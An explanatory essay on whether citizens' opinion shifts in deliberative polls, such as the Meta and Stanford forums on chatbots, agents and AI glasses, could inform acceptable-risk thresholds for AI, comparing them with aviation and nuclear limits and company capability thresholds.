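# Should Opinion Changes in Deliberative Polls Count as Evidence of Acceptable AI Risk?

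## What are a deliberative poll and an acceptable risk level?

A deliberative poll is a survey that researchers give twice to the same representative sample of the public. Between the two surveys, participants read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the method in 1988. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, at which 301 people from across Britain discussed rising crime and what to do about it. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, organisers have run more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both types of mini-public,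 a small, randomly selected group of citizens who meet to deliberate.

An acceptable risk level is the highest probability of a specified harm that a person or a society would accept in return for a specified benefit. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and shipping have long set such levels in their rules. Artificial intelligence has no agreed level, but every company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on behalf of other people.

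Deliberative polls and acceptable risk levels have mostly separate literatures, but both are relevant to a practical question. If a representative group of citizens changes its mind about the dangers of AI after learning about and discussing them, should its new opinion help decide how much danger is too much?

### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll starts with a random sample. For America in One Room, a deliberative poll on five national issues held in Dallas in September 2019, the survey organisation NORC recruited 523 registered voters from a nationally representative panel (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005), Fishkin and Luskin insist on random selection because it gives every citizen an equal chance of taking part, produces samples that resemble the population on average,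 and lets researchers calculate a margin of error. People can still decline the invitation, so participants are partly self-selected. Fishkin and Luskin found that participants were older, better educated and more interested in the topic than people who did not attend, though usually not by much.

Before anyone sees any material, the researchers survey the whole sample to record its baseline opinion. In Dallas, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").

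The organisers then send out a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board, usually of people with a stake in different sides of the issue, checks it for balance and accuracy. Participants often start deliberating at this point, weeks before the event. They know the event will be public and quite possibly televised, so they follow the news more closely and argue about the issue with their families. Fishkin and Luskin regard this early phase as useful but lopsided, because people mostly talk to others like themselves and turn to sources they already agree with.

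At the event, which typically lasts a weekend, the organisers assign participants at random to small groups. The Dallas groups averaged about 13 people, who stayed together throughout. A moderator, which in some newer designs is software, runs each group's discussion. Moderators keep things civil, encourage quiet people to speak, restrain talkative ones and make sure the group covers all the main arguments in the briefing document. The groups don't have to reach agreement, but they must come up with questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians with differing views in a plenary session. Participants ask what a policy would cost, what would follow from it and what the country would have to give up. These questions seldom have a plain factual answer, and the panellists argue about them. In Dallas, 90-minute small-group and plenary sessions alternated from Thursday to Sunday.

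At the end, participants answer the original questions again. These answers are the post-deliberation opinion, and their difference from the baseline is the shift. Some polls also give participants a questionnaire on arrival. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) explains that comparing the final answers with the initial interview measures the effect of the whole process, including the weeks of reading and arguing at home, while comparing them with the answers on arrival measures the effect of the weekend alone.

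A raw shift can be large. In a 2009 poll in Poznań, Poland, on what to do with a football stadium after the European championship, support for having the city pay for it fell from 27% to 7%. But opinion sometimes changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the event, such as a scandal or a new government report that everybody in the country hears about. For this reason a good many deliberative polls, though not all, have a control group of people who answer the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. The shift net of the control group is then

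shift = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose support for a licensing rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group. The event then accounts for 11 of the 15 points. In Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues found that the 844 members of the control group hardly changed their views on the policy questions that most divided the parties, so subtracting the control group's change made little difference. On a few of these questions, participants from one party shifted by around 40 percentage points.

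### What the public would think

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to fix a weakness in ordinary polling. One citizen among millions has little influence on policy and so has little reason to study it, which social scientists call rational ignorance. People still give an opinion when pollsters ask for one. The political scientist Philip Converse called answers that people make up on the spot "nonattitudes", and Fishkin and Luskin think that much of what conventional polls record is only slightly firmer. Fishkin's 1991 book, as quoted in Democracy Journal, describes a deliberative poll as a model of "what the public would think" after a proper opportunity to study the matter.

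Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the considered judgement from a deliberative poll is a hypothetical public will, and that the actual public, which has not read the briefing papers or deliberated, may well think otherwise. They add that participants can only choose among options that somebody else has written. This matters a good deal for risk, because asking whether AI regulation should be "stricter" will not produce a probability that a regulator could use, however carefully participants deliberate.

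Researchers call the ideal behind Fishkin's sentence a full-consideration attitude. This is the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited time to reflect, and so the opinion that best fits their own values and interests. Nobody can observe it. Participants get only limited information and time to reflect in a weekend, so we can say at most that their opinions after deliberation are closer to their full-consideration attitudes than their baseline opinions were. Whether they are closer depends on what changed people's minds. Good arguments and accurate facts should bring people closer, but group polarization, the movement of a group's average opinion towards the extreme it already leaned to, might take them further away. The data would show a shift in either case.

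Advocates of deliberative polling want governments to act on the results. Fishkin and colleagues write that a sample's considered judgements can serve "as a recommendation about what should be done". Fishkin's *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* proposes the method for major national decisions. A recommendation about how much risk to accept would be unusual, because opinions about risk have several parts that a survey question can easily fail to separate.

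### Risk estimates, risk attitudes and acceptable risk levels

Suppose Ana and Ben are each thinking of commuting by motorcycle, which would save them forty minutes a day over the bus. Ana's risk estimate is that a year of riding carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, while Ben's is 1 in 1,000. Both would accept at most a 1 in 5,000 chance to save that time, so they have the same acceptable risk level. Ana buys the motorcycle and Ben stays on the bus. If Ben reads the accident statistics and comes to agree with Ana's estimate, he will start riding too, because his risk estimate will have fallen below his unchanged acceptable risk level.

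Carla has read the same statistics and agrees with the figure of 1 in 10,000. She stays on the bus because she would accept at most 1 in 100,000. She differs from Ana in her risk attitude, meaning how willing she is to accept a given chance of harm in return for a given benefit. Showing her the statistics again will not change her decision. But if the bus company closed the route and the motorcycle now saved her two hours a day, her acceptable risk level could rise without any change in her risk attitude.

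Let B be how much a person values the benefit, L how bad the harm would be on the same scale, and p the probability of the harm. In the simplest model, the activity is worthwhile as long as p × L is no larger than B, so the acceptable risk level is B divided by L. Under this model, Ana's limit of 1 in 5,000 means that she gives death 5,000 times the weight of a year of shorter commutes, and Carla's limit means that she gives it 100,000 times the weight. The model leaves out any extra caution people feel when they distrust the estimate of p, which is a serious omission for AI.

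Someone who tells a pollster that AI developers should slow down may think a catastrophe is likely, or may think it is very unlikely but still not worth risking. If that person changes position during a weekend of deliberation, they may have revised their estimate of the probability, their attitude to risk or their view of the benefits. Experts disagree about the probability, but they are still better placed than a random sample to estimate it. A random sample might help set a limit by showing what level of risk people find acceptable, but pollsters have to ask about that level separately.

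### How regulators set limits

An acceptable risk level becomes a risk threshold when a regulator writes it into a rule. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed how several industries use risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, to see what AI regulators could borrow. Some of the limits they cite are below. A limit of 10⁻⁶ means one in a million, and 10⁻⁷ is ten times stricter.

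| Setting | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| Many regulators, various industries | Death of an individual | 10⁻⁶ per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ per year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
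| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ per year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

Several of these rules set two risk limits. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and nobody needs to do anything more if the risk is below the lower one. Between the two, a principle that began in British safety law requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain.

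Regulators have largely agreed on an acceptable risk of one in a million per year for the death of a single person, but they have not agreed on a limit for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable limit ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ in Switzerland, a factor of 100,000. On average, the British limit allows one death per thousand years from accidents of that size, and the Swiss limit allows one per hundred million years. Some of the gap presumably reflects the different activities being regulated. But a limit reflects how much danger a society will accept, so better data on accident rates would not bring the two countries together. Most of the severe harms that people worry about from AI would involve many deaths, so there is no agreed limit to look up for them.

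The numbers also mean little unless we know which harms, people and period they cover. US authorities used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones, which added up to 90 in a million, although it looks more than three times as lax. American nuclear rules count the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to populations within fifty miles. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because the companies sell their services everywhere. They also suggest that a period of twelve months would suit the business calendar but miss a biological weapon that took several years to build. They would usually count only the risk that AI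 adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime. A ministry or a panel of citizens that proposes a limit for AI has to settle these points first.

Koessler and colleagues found three main methods for setting acceptable risk levels. One is to look at revealed preferences, the risks that people already run in practice. British regulators considered everyday activities such as driving, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, a competing source of electricity. The inference is shaky for AI because drivers choose to drive and get to their destination, while a person killed in an attack that an AI system helped to plan may never have used the system or gained anything from it.

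Most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, which may be why a limit of one in a million is so common. Copying keeps rules consistent, but it also means regulators adopt an earlier judgement without re-examining it. For AI, there may be no close counterpart to copy from, because no other industry offers comparable benefits.

The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have attempted systematically. Maritime regulators are the notable exception. They worked out how much benefit to society would justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue and using aviation as the model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since a fundamental scientific advance might add little to any company's revenue. The analysis also first requires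 value judgements that technical expertise does not settle: how to weigh different kinds of benefits and harms, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and whether it is worse to hold back a safe system or to release a dangerous one when the evidence is poor.

### How AI developers and governments define unacceptable risk

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each company could choose how to express its thresholds, for example as estimates of risk or as model capabilities. By the middle of that year, three developers had published detailed policies: Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three relied on capability thresholds, which are limits defined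 by what an AI system can do. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that it also defined them by capabilities.

In rough terms, the company sets a capability threshold by naming an ability that would worry it, such as giving someone usable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going ahead. The 2024 policies covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and a system's capacity to act autonomously, among other things.

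Developers prefer this approach mainly because they can test a model but cannot reliably estimate the harm it will do. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but AI developers have few past incidents to learn from. The worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and the probability of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and how well society has prepared. Intelligence agencies hold much of that information, while the companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. A company that had to meet a numerical limit would also have an incentive to produce a low estimate, which would be easy with so much uncertainty.

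Setting a capability threshold, however, does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A company that releases a model just below its threshold might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon, a far larger increase, or almost none. Koessler and colleagues observed that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. They recommend that a regulator or company first set a risk threshold, then map the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. Because the estimates are poor, they want the risk threshold to inform this choice without dictating it, but somebody still has to choose a number for the risk threshold first.

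European law allows for such a number but doesn't set one. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Regulators can use this compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but can learn very little from it about how dangerous any of them is. Providers of these models must then assess and reduce the risks. Article 56 of the Act, the legal basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. A regulator could satisfy that language with a risk threshold, a capability threshold, or neither.

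At the end of 2026, the main instruments in the United States are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord's four layers, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees all of it (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

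*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the accord have now agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards". The reported terms do not specify a probability of harm, or any other level, at which risk becomes unacceptable. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without having an agreed way to judge whether the remaining risk is too high.

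The reported terms also give the public no part in this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the president's message to the companies as an instruction to police themselves. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complains instead that the president has taken control of model releases "in near-total secrecy" and decides which standards a model must meet. On either account, a small number of people in companies and government decide how much risk is acceptable. The 2024 company policies, as Koessler and colleagues describe them, don't depend on any consultation either. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and that society needs to discuss what level of risk it is willing to accept. They mention public consultation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission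 used for its safety goals, as one way to involve the public.

### A further source for the limit

Responses to an open consultation come mainly from people who choose to take part, many of whom have a direct interest in the outcome. An ordinary survey of how much AI risk people would accept reaches a representative sample, but most respondents have had no reason to think about the question before. A deliberative poll is meant to give a representative sample time to reflect before answering. This combination is the basis for the proposal to use post-deliberation opinion in setting risk limits, alongside revealed preferences, borrowed thresholds and cost-benefit analysis.

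A regulator would have to specify a harm, a period and a benefit. For example, it might ask about the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people in a given year, and the medical and economic gains the country would forgo by holding the technology back. A representative sample would state the highest probability they would accept, go through the briefing, small groups and expert sessions, and then answer again. A control group would answer at the same times. Experts would still estimate how likely the attack is, and their estimate could be compared with the limit the participants set. Developers could then work backwards from that limit to the capabilities that should trigger safeguards.

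The proposal has a weaker and a stronger form. A regulator could treat the panel's figure as one piece of evidence and depart from it for stated reasons, or, in the stronger form, adopt the figure as a limit that binds millions of people who did not take part in the poll.

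## What do people say about AI risk before and after deliberating?

Ordinary opinion polls measure baseline opinion, because respondents answer without a briefing or a discussion. Pollsters usually ask whether people are worried about AI or think it is developing too fast. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) is more useful for setting a limit on acceptable risk, because respondents had to weigh a stated chance of catastrophe against a stated benefit. Researchers at the University of Queensland ran it with 933 Australians in 2025.

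### How much AI risk Australians would accept

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. About half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

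The question about the 1% risk comes closest to measuring an acceptable risk level, because it specifies both a probability and a benefit. In the simple model from the motorcycle example, someone who refuses a 1% risk thinks the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the benefits would be good. If half the sample refused, the median acceptable risk level for these benefits is about 1%, or somewhat lower if some of the other half were unsure.

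On the delay question, by contrast, respondents who support the delay think that removing 4.5 percentage points of risk is worth ten years without advanced AI. Their support doesn't show that they accept the remaining 0.5% risk (1 in 200), because they might prefer a longer delay or no advanced AI at all.

The aviation result suggests a far stricter limit. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and a 1% risk is 300,000 times as large. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe. Differences between the questions may explain this. As Noetel describes it, the aviation question mentioned no benefit, so respondents gave up nothing by asking for very safe products, whereas the other question offered 20 more years of life. But a regulator who wanted to know how much AI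 risk Australians will accept could get an answer of either 1% or 1 in 30 million from the same 933 people.

The results come from a technical report of 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel's article gives the percentages but not the exact questions, so readers can't tell whether "catastrophic" meant a million deaths or the end of humanity. Distrust also makes the answers harder to interpret. Only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so some respondents may have refused the 1% risk because they didn't believe it would stay at 1%.

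### Is AI 4,000 times as risky as flying?

Noetel also compares what Australians expect with what experts predict. Expert forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments see a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and on this basis he calls AI at least 4,000 times as risky as commercial aviation. But his aviation figure, 1 in 30 million, is the risk of a single flight, while the 2% covers three-quarters of a century. Even if the two were comparable, dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000.

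Noetel's article opens with an image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, which suggests that he was counting deaths. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times as many would be about 1,600 people a day, or roughly five full aircraft. Over the 75 years to 2100, that adds up to 45 million deaths. A 2% chance of catastrophe averages 45 million deaths only if the catastrophe kills about 2.25 billion people, and the article doesn't give a death toll. The image is also misleading because 1,600 deaths a day is an average across a small chance of an enormous loss and a large chance of no loss, not the number of people AI is killing now.

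Comparing the risks to one person over one year would be clearer. Someone who takes two flights a year has a 1 in 15 million chance of dying on one of them. A 2% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 per year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, AI would be 4,000 times as dangerous to this person as flying. For someone who takes ten flights a year, the ratio would be 800, or 80 if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity.

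On any of these assumptions, the forecasters' estimates put AI far outside aviation standards, so Noetel's broader point holds. The 4,000 figure doesn't mean much until someone specifies the size of the harm and the amount of flying.

### How the question changes the answer

Half of the voters in a September 2026 poll said that AI is moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Three weeks later, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The 14-point gap could come from the wording, but the polls also had different samples, so the gap is weak evidence that the wording affected the answers.

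Neither figure shows what people want done about AI, because someone who wants a six-month pause and someone who wants a permanent ban can both tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Open questions get very different answers from closed ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. An open question like this measures what is already on people's minds, whereas a closed question lets people pick AI from a list even if they had never thought of it as a cause of extinction.

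Whether people can decline to answer also matters. Respondents to SARA had to choose between two worries, and 74% were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little, while 26% were more concerned that it would regulate too much. Because they had to choose, the result doesn't show how many had no real view. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford surveyed 319 Americans about AI glasses before a deliberative poll and let them answer "don't know". Depending on the question, between 7% and 17% gave that answer or none (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

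The same 319 people answered very differently when the wording changed slightly. For example, 63% supported letting "workplaces-schools" set the rules for AI glasses at work and at school, but only 23% supported letting "companies" set them. The two proposals overlap because many workplaces are companies, but participants presumably took "companies" to mean the firms that make the glasses. In another pair of questions, 23% thought companies should decide how people use the glasses in public, but only 15% thought so when asked to imagine a future in which many people wear them.

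### What changed in Meta's 2023 forum

The largest set of before-and-after data on AI comes from a forum on how AI chatbots should behave towards their users, which Meta organised with Stanford's lab on 28 and 29 October 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited the 1,545 participants from its panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people served as control groups. YouGov ran its baseline survey before dividing willing respondents between deliberation and control. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later reanalysis, reports that this division was random. However, fewer than half of those invited to deliberate turned up.

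Each country deliberated separately, so *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four independent polls. Participants met by video in 166 small groups of about ten, according to *Science and Technology* by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Software moderated the discussions.

After deliberating, more people thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose by 4.1 percentage points in Brazil, 4.6 in Germany and the United States, and 8.8 in Spain. But more people also agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in the data they were trained on. That share rose from 57% to 69% in the United States, from 53% to 64% in Spain, and by 3 to 4 points in Brazil and Germany. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots raise privacy and security concerns rose from 59% to 69%.

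Some fears did recede. Brazilians became less likely to think that chatbots spread fake news (41% before, 32% after) or that students who use them will lose the ability to think critically (60% before, 53% after). Opinion on fake news hardly changed in the other three countries. Overall, participants saw more benefits in AI after deliberating and, on some questions, more problems. This is roughly what one would hope to see if they had paid attention to both sides of the briefing.

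Chang and colleagues don't compare any of these changes with the control groups, so their tables don't show how much would have happened without the forum. In the autumn of 2023, chatbots were still new to many people, and the share of participants who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys. Some participants may have warmed to AI because they had used it rather than because of the discussions.

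### Which changes survive the control comparison

For 36 of the proposals, Chang and colleagues subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. Across four countries, this gives 144 comparisons, of which 30 are statistically significant (11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States). If the forum had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. The forum therefore did change some opinions, but chance or outside events could explain many of the raw shifts.

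These examples show what the subtraction does. Ratings ran from 0 to 10, as in Dallas.

| Country and proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: use past conversations without informing the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States: the same proposal | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Germany: make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 (not significant) |
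| Germany: rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Germany: let people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing | −0.12 | −0.57 | +0.45 |

The results on chatbots' use of past conversations are the most convincing. Participants became more opposed to letting a chatbot draw on a user's old conversations without telling the user, and the net shift was significant in three of the four countries. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%. Participants also became more favourable to this use when the user knows about it and can see and delete the history. That net shift was significant in every country except Germany. Both results concern consent and control over personal data.

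The German results are less reliable. German participants turned sharply against very humanlike chatbots, but so did Germans who had not deliberated, and the difference between the two groups was small. More than half of the largest German net shift, on national sources, came from the control group moving in the opposite direction. In the last row, participants' views barely changed, but the control group became more opposed, so subtracting its change from theirs produced a significant net shift in favour.

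The subtraction is reliable only if the two groups start with similar views. In Germany, they differed significantly at baseline on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. The 13 include the last two proposals in the table, on which the control group started out more favourable than the participants and then moved towards them.

People sometimes wanted less protection after deliberating. Before the forum, a third of Americans wanted a chatbot to remind users that it is a bot every time it responds. Afterwards 19% did, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. In Spain, support for constant reminders fell from 22% to 6%. In both countries, the shift towards fewer reminders was larger than the control group's change.

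### Rising enthusiasm and falling baselines

Meta and Stanford ran another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated on 19 proposals, with around 1,000 more in control groups. Participants preferred agents that ask for consent and are open about what they're doing. After deliberating, fewer of them thought proactive agents were intrusive. They also became less likely to believe AI will make people feel less lonely, although agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in all four countries at the previous year's forum.

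The 319 Americans took part in the next forum, held in November 2025 on AI glasses. The lab's report on it gives figures from all three forums on whether participants think AI has a positive impact on their lives, combining questions about everyday life, work and personal life.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
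| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Opinion rose in all ten samples. Even without a control comparison, the forums probably made people more positive, because outside events are unlikely to have pushed opinion the same way in nine countries over three different years.

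The American figures also fell sharply between forums. In 2023, half of the American sample saw AI as positive before deliberating. In 2025, 38% did before deliberating and 47% did after a weekend of deliberation. So Americans who had deliberated in 2025 were less positive than Americans who had not yet deliberated in 2023. (The lab reports a 9.7-point fall between the two post-deliberation figures, but the figures it gives differ by 7.2 points.) The samples and topics differed, which may account for some of the fall. Still, the year of an American forum seems to have mattered at least as much as whether people had deliberated.

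None of this measures risk. A person can find AI useful at work and still think it might help somebody build a biological weapon. In the motorcycling model, these questions cover the benefit but not the probability or severity of the harm.

### How people with no opinion make up their minds

The survey on AI glasses had a "don't know" option, so its results show shifts from having no answer to having an opinion, which averages hide. One proposal was that the glasses should always process the wearer's surroundings and decide for themselves when to record. Opposition rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. On balance, most of the new opponents came from people who had started with no answer (down 9 points) or in the middle of the scale (down 6 points), rather than from supporters.

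Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39% after deliberation. The share with no answer fell by the same amount, and the average rating barely changed. Deliberation mostly led undecided people to take a position, though the headline percentages alone could suggest that it had won people over to government control.

Fishkin, who wanted to get beyond nonattitudes, would probably count this as a success. But it means an 18-point shift can happen without many people giving up a view they held.

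Participants also rejected having no rules at all, and support for having none in public places fell from 36% to 24%. But after deliberating, 68% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms, and 80% wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises. The lab had a control group for this forum too, but its report uses the group only to check that the two samples were alike at the start, so none of these shifts is measured against changes in the control group.

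The lab also tested participants' knowledge. The share who could pick an accurate description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%. The share who correctly identified what kind of data large language models use rose from 12% to 13%. Participants learned the vocabulary but much less about how the systems work, which is one more reason to leave estimates of particular failures to experts.

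### Public services, Colorado and AI agents

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) describe a Norwegian deliberative poll on using AI to help decide where refugees should live, how to run a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. They surveyed participants and a control group before and after. Once participants knew more about these uses of AI, they were more supportive of them overall. NORCE, the research centre that hosted the study, reports on its project page, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, that participants still had significant concerns, which varied with their party and their social and economic background.

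The control group makes this better evidence than the raw rise in positive views at Meta's forums. It is also closer to the question of acceptable risk, because the people who would suffer from mistakes are mostly not the people giving their opinion. A bad prediction about parole can keep a harmless prisoner in jail or release someone who goes on to hurt a stranger. But participants could have become more supportive for at least two reasons, and the finding fits either. They may have learned that the systems make fewer mistakes than they had feared, which would change their estimate of the risk. Or they may have decided that the same number of mistakes was worth tolerating for faster or more consistent decisions.

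In October 2025, Stanford's lab ran a poll about Colorado's 2024 act regulating algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals on consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use the systems. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The lab's summary gives no results.

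The Colorado sample had only 52 people. Even with perfect random sampling, a percentage from a group that small has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a large shift would stand out. Colorado also later replaced the act, in May 2026, before its main rules had taken effect. A working group of business, education and consumer-rights advocates had already agreed on a plan for new rules, as TSS Colorado reports in *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

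In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents that Stanford organised with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives the main findings in words. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports much the same and adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

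Stanford planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published a list of technology polls in *Understanding AI Adoption* for its July 2026 symposium, but the list still ends with the 2025 forums.

### Support for safeguards is not an acceptable risk level

These deliberative polls measure support for particular uses of AI and particular safeguards, and none has published an acceptable probability of harm. Chang and colleagues introduce the 2023 forum by noting that some users like a chatbot's risky answers, and ask "how much is too much?" But the 36 proposals with a control comparison all concern what kinds of chatbots people would allow and on what conditions. Participants weren't asked to accept or reject a stated chance of harm, either in those proposals or in the questions about AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial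 Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a poll the lab ran in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information, which is also a question about a use.

Support for a safeguard doesn't show exactly how much risk a person would accept. Suppose someone refuses to let an AI agent make payments, then agrees once the agent has to ask for her approval first. If she thinks the agent would make a costly mistake in 1 payment out of 100 on its own, and in 1 out of 10,000 with her approval, the most risk she would accept could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 100. That limit may not have changed during the weekend, because the safeguard lowered the risk. Researchers can't work out even that range unless the survey asks for her estimates.

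The rise in positive views is also weak evidence that people will accept more risk. If people see larger benefits in AI and nothing else changes, the simple model implies that they should accept more risk. But participants in 2023 also became more convinced that chatbots reproduce biases, and in several countries they became more worried about privacy. These beliefs could make them want tighter limits. Without a question about trading risk for benefits, we can't tell which effect was larger.

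SARA asked about the trade, but its respondents did not deliberate. A deliberative poll with a question like the one about the 1% risk would need to define the catastrophe and offer a range of probabilities well below 1%, since half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. It would also need to ask separately how likely participants think the catastrophe is, so that organisers could tell whether people had changed the level of risk they would accept or only their estimate of the danger.

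## Does deliberation make people more or less willing to accept a hazard?

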